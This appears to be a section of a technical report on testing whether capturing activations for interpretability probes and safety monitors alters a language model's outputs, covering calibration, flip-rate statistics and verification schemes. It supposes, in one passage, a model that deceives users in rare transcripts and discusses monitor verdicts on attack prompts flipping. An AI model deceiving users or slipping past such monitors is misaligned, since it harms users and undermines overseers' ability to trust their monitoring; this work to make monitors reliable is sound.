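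Causal checks also help rule out rounding as the source of a finding. For example, a feature may seem to represent a person's name. If removing it prevents the model from using the name, and adding it to another prompt makes the model produce the name, rounding is an unlikely explanation for both results. But if all of these tests use the same hooked copy, they show only that the finding holds in that copy. If the copy lacks the original model's soft-cap, the results can be consistent with each other and still not describe the original model.

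### Rare behaviours and single transcripts

Averaging helps less when a study concerns a few unusual cases. In Wu and Xu's tests, compared with fp32, fused attention in bf16 changed the most probable token for only 1.8% of questions. All of those changes were among the 39 questions where the top two logits were less than 0.25 apart, and 23% of that group changed. A study that selects such near-ties would therefore be affected much more often than the overall rate.

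Suppose a model deceives the user in 10 of 10,000 transcripts. A researcher regenerates all 10,000 with activation capture on and finds eight cases, seven of the original ten and one new one. The overall rate has fallen by only 0.02 percentage points, but three of the ten transcripts that needed explaining no longer contain deception. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model behaves better when someone reads its activations.

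Compression could also affect rare abilities more than common ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that some small, heavily quantised models still write rare words that they can no longer define. The paper suggests that a single feature may remain usable when blurred, while a precise meaning is lost because it depends on many weak features, but it didn't examine the models' activations to test this. Capture causes far less rounding, so the result is at most a reason to check rare behaviours separately.

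For a single transcript, the researcher can replay the saved tokens to keep the text the same. At most tokens, one continuation is clearly the most likely, and the replay should give much the same explanation as the original run. If the deception began at a token where two continuations were almost equally likely, activations can help explain why both were likely, but the choice between them may have depended on rounding. A claim that a particular feature caused the deception would need evidence that changing the feature shifts the probability by more than rounding does, preferably across many similar prompts.

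## How to test that capture does not interfere

A test of non-interference runs the same inputs through a model with capture off and with capture on, then checks whether the difference is larger than the difference between two runs with capture off. Few developers of capture tools have published such a test. Ko and colleagues state that reading activations with vLLM Hook does not change the model's generation, but they report no comparison of outputs. Khatri tests whether Undercurrent captures the right tensor but does not test whether capturing it changes the answer. Yu and colleagues compared outputs bit for bit at each capture point, and Blum and colleagues report identical tokens.

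### Fixing the configuration

The tester should first write down everything that can change the arithmetic. This includes the exact weights, the type and number of GPUs, and the versions of the engine, PyTorch and CUDA. It also includes the number formats of the weights and the KV cache, the attention implementation, the compilation and CUDA graph settings, the batch size, the decoding settings and the random seed. The engine's start-up log is a better record than the command line, because engines sometimes ignore an option without warning.

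Researchers can easily lose track of which library version an experiment used. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes what its captured values mean in Transformers 5.19.0, but its experiments ran in cloud notebooks that didn't pin a version. The same service offered 5.20.1 when someone checked afterwards.

The plain run and the captured run should both receive token numbers instead of text, because a difference in chat template or system prompt between them would look like a large observer effect. Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that run Llama 3.1 8B and found that several diverged from a local copy. Two of them used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

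The KV cache can also spoil the comparison. If the prompt's keys and values are still cached from the first run, the second run reuses them and skips the prefill, which hides any effect of capture on the prompt's computation. Restarting the server between runs or turning off prefix caching avoids this. Blum and colleagues note that ORIGAMI can't yet run different monitors for requests that share a cached prefix.

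### Comparing plain with plain

Two runs with capture off should produce identical bits on most engines if they process the same requests in the same batches. The noise floor is then zero, so any difference that appears with capture on must come from capture. If the bits differ between the two runs, the tester should find out why before going further. The cause may be a nondeterministic kernel or an unseeded random draw.

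The analysis code also needs a repeatability check. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* retrained all 864 probes on the same stored activations and got exactly the same accuracy in all 7,776 evaluations. The differences it reports therefore come from the activations, not from probe training.

It also helps to alternate runs with capture off and on, for example off, on, on, off. If every plain run comes first, a gradual change in the machine looks like an effect of capture. In Khatri's speed benchmark, the model without probes ran first, and several versions with probes came out faster, by up to 6.4%. Probes can't plausibly speed a model up by that much, and Khatri treats the differences as noise.

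### Adding one thing at a time

A complete capture pipeline changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference from the plain model. The tester can add the parts one at a time and compare each stage with the one before.

| Stage | What it adds | Likely cause if the numbers change here |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model in the mode that capture needs | Eager execution or another attention implementation | Replaced kernels |
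| Empty hook | A function that reads and returns nothing | A graph break that splits a fused kernel |
| Copy on the GPU | A write to a buffer | Extra rounding, or a hook that edits or returns a tensor |
| Transfer to the CPU | Waiting, and use of the link | Memory that the program reuses too early, or changed batches |
| Full pipeline under real load | Probes, storage and many users | Smaller batches, evictions or delayed passes |

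Compilers remove operations whose results are never used, so an empty hook or a copy that no later step reads may be missing from the compiled code. The copy should go to a buffer that the program inspects after each pass, and the buffer's contents should change from pass to pass.

In the last stage, an extra run can separate the effect of using memory from the effect of copying. The tester turns capture off and reserves an unused buffer the same size as the capture buffer. If the outputs change in the same way as they did with capture on, the lost memory is the likely cause.

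Every test also needs a deliberate fault, to show that it can detect one. Karvonen and colleagues did this for their method by making the sampler choose at random for 1% of tokens. For capture, the tester could round the queries of an fp32 model to bf16, or move one activation by a single bf16 step. If the test still shows no difference, the hook may be inactive, or active in both runs.

### Comparing logits and later activations

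Comparing output text is the least sensitive test, because most rounding differences never change a token. Logits are better to compare, and they are available with capture off. Activations are not available with capture off, but the tester can leave a few harmless capture points on in both runs, such as the MLP outputs in Qwen3-0.6B, and switch only the new capture on and off. Having those points in every layer could show where capturing the queries first has an effect.

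If all values match through layer 11 but the output of layer 12 differs at token 40, the cause is probably in layer 12 at that token or just before it. Because attention is causal, the search should start with the earliest token that differs and then find the earliest layer that differs there.

This works only while both runs process the same text, so the tester should force both to use the same saved tokens. Feeding the tokens in, one decode pass at a time, keeps the original kernels. If nobody saved the tokens, the tester can roughly judge whether the texts diverged by measuring the distance between the two runs' activations in an early layer. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, rounding moved the third layer's activations by about 0.3% of their length, while different tokens moved them by about 100%. A cut-off at 10% reproduced the true share of diverged texts to within one percentage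 point on average.

Several measures are useful, and each misses something:

- **Bit comparison** gives the share of elements that are exactly equal. It detects everything but doesn't show how large a difference is.
- **Distance in steps** counts the representable numbers between two values. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, a change of batch size moved the typical element by two to four steps in both bf16 and fp16, so the count is easy to compare across formats.
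- **Relative distance** is ‖x_on − x_off‖ / ‖x_off‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of a vector.
- **Divergence between output distributions** is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i in the two runs. It ignores a constant added to all the logits, which has no effect on the model's choice.
- **Flip rates** ignore every change that leaves the token or verdict the same.

Relative distance can hide a large change if one element dominates the vector. Suppose a vector has one element of 1,000 and 4,095 elements of about 1, so its length is 1,002. If every small element changes by 10%, the relative distance is only 0.64%. A probe that relies on the small elements could still give a different score.

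The fair way to compare freely generated text is prompt by prompt. The tester counts the prompts whose answers differ at all and notes the first differing token in each, because all later differences follow from it.

### Setting the tolerance

If the noise floor is zero, the test can require bitwise identity. Otherwise, the tester has to decide how much difference to accept. A common choice is PyTorch's `allclose` function with a fixed threshold, but this can be too loose for small values. For example, with an absolute tolerance of 0.01, activations of 0.005 and −0.004 count as equal even though they have opposite signs.

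*MKEvolve* (2026), a system in which language models write GPU kernels, sets tolerances from measurements. The right tolerance depends on the number format, the operation, the matrix sizes and the data, so MKEvolve runs each operation 20 times and sets the tolerance at the largest error of a correct run plus three standard deviations. It also checks every intermediate tensor, because the effect of a bug may be too small to see in the final output.

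The same method works for capture. Suppose 20 pairs of plain runs give a relative distance of at most 1.2% in layer 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The tolerance for that layer is then 1.5%, so a capture that moves the activations by 4% fails. The plain runs must vary in the same ways as the later comparison, so if the comparison under load mixes batch sizes, the plain runs must mix them too.

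A tolerance of this kind can't detect an effect about as large as the noise. Let s be the typical size of each run's rounding error and b the size of the shift that capture adds. If they are independent, the squared distances are on average

plain against plain: 2s²

plain against capture: 2s² + b²

If b equals s, the typical distance rises by only 22%, since √(3/2) ≈ 1.22. In the example, a distance of 1.1% might become 1.34%, which is still under the limit. But an average over many prompts can reveal the increase, so the tester should compare the whole distributions of distances as well as checking for single values above the limit.

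*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying commercial language models, derives limits from the arithmetic itself. For example, the error of a sum of products is at most

γ × Σⱼ |aⱼbⱼ|

where γ depends on the number format and on how many additions follow one another. In fp32 with 4,096 successive additions, γ is about 0.00024. If the products add up to 100 when their signs are ignored but to 1 with their signs, the error can be as large as 0.024, or 2.4% of the result. If they all have the same sign, it can't exceed 0.024%.

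Such a limit needs no calibration runs, and any error above it is too large to be rounding. However, it describes the worst case for one operation. Over 32 layers, the worst cases would multiply into a limit too loose to be useful, so it suits single steps better than whole models. Because a loose limit weakens a test, *FlashProve-Next* caps the limits that a provider may choose.

### Checking that the model used the captured value

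A hook can record the wrong value without changing the model's output, so comparing outputs won't reveal the error. To detect it, the tester has to recompute the next operation from the captured value and compare the result with what the model computed. For example, if a hook captures the vector that enters a matrix multiplication, multiplying that vector by the model's weights should give the captured output of the multiplication.

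In the earlier example of a kernel that squares a number, this check detects a rounded copy because the recomputed result is 0 and the model's isn't. Comparing the model's output with capture on and off would miss that error. When capture splits the kernel instead, the model also gets 0, so the recomputed result matches and only the comparison with capture off detects the change.

The recomputation should use the same kernel and batch shape as the model. Otherwise it needs a tolerance, and a small error in the record may fall within that tolerance. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another verification scheme, checks randomly chosen values this way and lists what remains unchecked, including layers and elements outside the sample, deviations within the tolerance, and errors in the step's inputs unless a separate check covers them. A chain of checks through neighbouring layers can catch some of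 these input errors.

Khatri's test for Undercurrent compares the residual stream captured in Transformers with the one captured in vLLM. It uses a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2, both with random weights in fp32. It includes both architectures because they return their layer outputs differently in vLLM. The captured vectors of the first and last layers must match at every token to within a relative error of 0.001. Capturing the MLP's update by mistake would give an error of about 1, far above that limit. Undercurrent 0.1.0 passed with vLLM 0.28.0. Tests on tiny models are good for finding a wrong tensor or a misplaced row, but tiny models may run different kernels from a full-sized model, so you can learn little from them about the full-sized model's rounding.

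Two programs can save different hidden states without either being wrong. In the Llama and Qwen2 code of Transformers 5.19.0, the last entry in the list of hidden states is taken after the final normalisation, while all the others are the raw residual stream. vLLM's built-in feature saves the last layer without that normalisation, so the two would agree at every layer except the last.

### How many prompts to test

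If each prompt has a chance p of showing a flip, the chance that n independent prompts show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: no flips in n prompts shows, with 95% confidence, that the flip rate is below about 3/n.

| Prompts with no flips | Flip rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
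| 3,900 | 0.077% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, rounding changed 0.076% of verdicts on prompts. At that rate, a tester would need about 3,900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed verdict. With 1,000 prompts, there is a 47% chance of seeing none, and the tester could wrongly conclude that verdicts never change. If one verdict changes in n prompts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of change is about 4.7/n, and if two change, it is about 6.3/n.

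The prompts have to be independent. The same paper found no changed verdicts among 201,960 when it varied the batch size in fp32. If the verdicts were independent, that would limit the flip rate to 0.0015%. But they come from 1,870 texts, each used with three models, three types of probe, three pairs of batch sizes and four token positions. If a text far from one probe's threshold is also far from the others', its verdicts aren't separate pieces of evidence. Counting each text only once gives a limit of 0.16%. The limit that the evidence supports is somewhere between the two.

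A monitor's operator also needs to test a separate sample of attacks. If capture changes none of the monitor's verdicts on 300 attack prompts, it could still change the verdict on up to 1% of attacks, no matter how many harmless prompts the test included.

Testing only close calls requires fewer runs with capture on. Suppose that, out of 3,900 prompts, only 2%, or 78, have scores in the plain model close enough to the threshold to flip. If none of those 78 flips with capture on, the flip rate is limited to 3.8% for close calls and therefore to 0.077% overall, the same limit as running all 3,900 would give. This shortcut is valid only if the tester knows that the other scores can't move far enough to cross the threshold, which requires measuring the size of the changes first.

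### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that capture has no effect. With a small sample, the test is likely to show no significant difference even if capture does harm.

An equivalence test assumes that the difference is unacceptably large unless the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses the largest acceptable difference in either direction, called the margin. The tester then computes a 90% confidence interval for the true difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin, which is the same as testing each side at the 5% level.

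The table shows two imaginary tests of a model's accuracy, with a margin of one percentage point.

| | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Right only with capture off | 10 | 100 |
| Right only with capture on | 5 | 50 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 90% confidence interval | −1.1 to +0.1 | −0.7 to −0.3 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Equal to within one point? | Not shown | Yes |

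The small test finds no significant difference but can't rule out a loss of more than a point. The large test detects a loss and shows that it is small enough to accept.

Accuracy hides flips that cancel out, so the flip rate needs its own margin. If plain runs already differ from each other, the relevant quantity is the flip rate between plain and capture runs minus the rate between two plain runs. Suppose the plain-to-plain rate is 2% and the tester wants to show that capture adds less than 0.5 percentage points. If capture adds nothing, the test needs about 9,700 prompts for an 80% chance of success, treating the two rates as independent. If the plain-to-plain rate is zero, 600 prompts without a flip are enough. Removing the noise before the test therefore helps much more than adding prompts.

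### ORIGAMI's identical tokens

Blum and colleagues rightly compared ORIGAMI's unsteered tokens with those of a vLLM server that never had a monitor installed. The tokens matched, which makes gross errors unlikely, such as a hook that returns the wrong tensor or an attention kernel that leaves out a mask.

However, the claim is a single sentence that doesn't give the number of prompts, the decoding settings or any comparison of logits, and doesn't specify whether read-only monitors were running. ORIGAMI's speed tests used 250 prompts with answers of 128 tokens. If the output check used the same set, it covered 32,000 tokens, but by the rule of three, the answers to up to 1.2% of such prompts could still change. Longer answers would have more chances to diverge.

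Perfect agreement is also surprising for a busy server, given how often Xin and colleagues saw text change with load. Blum and colleagues probably kept the batches the same in both runs or used a fairly small set of prompts. If they kept the batches the same, the check couldn't have detected changes caused by a monitor's use of memory.

The logits or activations can also change even when the tokens stay the same. Changed logits would alter token probabilities under sampling, and changed activations could alter a probe's output. Both changes are plausible in ORIGAMI because some of its monitors break fusions.

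Joshi and colleagues describe a distinction from high-performance computing between external determinism, where the final results are the same across runs, and internal determinism, where every step is the same. A chatbot's user may need only external determinism, but someone who studies or monitors the steps needs internal determinism, and matching tokens aren't evidence of that.

### Borrowing from inference verification

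A capture test must tolerate ordinary rounding noise and still detect real changes. The same problem arises in checking whether a provider that sells access to an open model is running that model or a cheaper substitute, which customers can't see. Verification methods replay the provider's text on a trusted copy of the model and measure the difference.

*TOPLOC* compares the final hidden activations. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest elements of one activation in 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activation and counts how many of those elements differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. Where the exponents match, it measures how far apart the remaining digits are. In bf16, it rejects an answer if more than 38 exponents differ or if the remaining digits differ by more than 10 steps on average.

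| Difference between provider and verifier | Different exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Another GPU or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Same or another attention kernel | At most 28 |
| Altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Another model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC accepted every combination of three attention implementations, so if capture changed a model's attention kernel, TOPLOC would probably still accept the answer. It is designed to ignore such differences, so it uses only the largest elements, which rounding affects least. After 2,048 generated tokens, 99.5% of the exponents matched among the 128 largest elements, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096. A capture test should also include the small elements, where a rounding change is easiest to find.

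TOPLOC can detect a severe loss of precision. When the verifier ran in fp32, it rejected every answer from a bf16 model. The average difference was at least 27,892 fp32 steps, compared with at most 180 when both ran in fp32. TOPLOC should therefore detect a hook that made most of an fp32 model run in bf16. However, its experiments in vLLM collected the activations through a hook, so they include no answers from a run with capture off.

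Karvonen and colleagues' DiFR has a version that needs only tokens, so it suits this purpose better. The provider and the verifier sample with the same random seed. If the verifier would have picked the same token, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is how far the verifier's token leads the provider's, including the sampling noise. A tester could generate one set of answers with capture off and another with capture on, score both against the same trusted copy of the model, and compare the scores.

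The method needs many tokens to detect small changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether it could detect an 8-bit KV cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B, scoring detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With false alarms limited to 1%, the score was 0.59 for 300 tokens, 0.93 for 3,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. A version that compares compressed activations reached almost 1.00 with 16 tokens, because activations differ even when the tokens match. The extra bf16 rounding from a capture point is much finer than 8-bit rounding, so it would probably be much harder to detect.

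The test also depends on which differences count as normal. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, text generated in Hugging Face Transformers had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the 8-bit KV cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left Transformers out of the normal range for that model. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Transformers differed no more than the other honest set-ups did. Including several GPUs and engines in the calibration may widen the normal range enough to hide an observer effect. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using an 8-bit KV cache to define how much noise to accept, which is sensible for checking a provider but allows too much noise for testing capture.

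An interference test that relies on an average can miss rare faults. In one of the tests with random sampling errors, DiFR's average score failed to detect the fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but when Karvonen and colleagues kept only the most extreme scores, they detected it reliably in 10,000 tokens. Small systematic changes may show up only in large samples. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing framework, collects the distances between logits over many requests because the distributions for unaltered and altered models can be told apart only in aggregate.

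### Fixed-order kernels or production conditions

Batch-invariant kernels reduce the noise floor to zero. Karvonen and colleagues point out that verification then only requires checking for exact equality, provided the software and hardware stay the same. In a capture test, a single differing bit would show interference, so these kernels are useful for testing hook code that edits or returns a tensor.

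Passing this test in deterministic mode doesn't mean that capture is harmless on the normal server, because deterministic mode may lack the fused kernel that capture would split. Deterministic mode also removes the effect of batch size, and a capture buffer may change a busy server's answers mainly by making its batches smaller.

A useful compromise is to test the production kernels with fixed batches. The tester runs the normal compiled engine offline and gives it the same requests in the same order and the same batches each time. The noise floor should again be close to zero, but the engine now uses the same fusions as in production. The test should cover several batch sizes, including one small enough to trigger the fusions and kernels that the engine uses only in decode passes.

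The last test has to use real or replayed traffic, because only that includes changing batches, evictions and full buffers. Here the noise floor is above zero, so the tester needs larger samples and an equivalence margin. Randomly assigning each request to a server with or without capture keeps the two groups comparable. The logs should include batch sizes, evictions and missing records, because these may explain a change in the flip rate.

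Joshi and colleagues oppose making deterministic inference the default, although they accept its value for debugging and regression tests. They argue that one fixed answer per prompt hides rare dangerous outputs, which appear only when a tester samples many times. This is a reason to add sampled answers to the last stage, especially for a safety monitor. The earlier stages can still use fixed-order kernels, because they test whether the arithmetic has changed.

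### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs with capture off differ | Changing batches, a random draw or a kernel that isn't deterministic | Fix the batches and the seed, and replace the kernel or measure the noise floor |
| Numbers change in eager mode before any hook is present | Replaced kernels | Generate the text in the same mode, or capture inside the compiled graph |
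| An empty hook changes the logits | A graph break that splits a fused kernel | Rewrite the hook so that the compiler can trace it, or wrap it as a custom operator |
| A copy changes the output in bf16 but not in fp32 | Extra rounding of a value that normally stays on the chip | Capture a nearby value that is already in memory, and compute the wanted one from it |
| A copy changes the output by a similar amount in both formats | A hook that edits or returns a tensor | Clone before editing, and return nothing |
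| Switching attention implementation changes the output by a similar amount in both formats | A missing mask or soft-cap | Use an implementation that supports all of the model's features |
| The output changes only under load | Smaller batches, evictions or delayed passes | Reserve the same memory with capture off, or use batch-invariant kernels |
| The output is identical, but the next operation can't be reproduced | The wrong tensor, a rounded copy or old data | Check the capture point, store the value in fp32, and wait for the transfer to finish |
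| Every pass gives the same captured vector | A reference to memory that the program reuses | Clone the tensor in each pass |
| Tokens match, but a probe's verdict changes | A score close to the threshold | Compare scores as well as verdicts, and send close calls to a second classifier |
| A deliberate fault has no effect | A hook that never runs, or one that runs in both runs | Restart the engine, and compile the plain model without the hook |
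| Records from long prompts are missing | A full buffer | Choose the requests to record at random beforehand, and log the ones that are lost |
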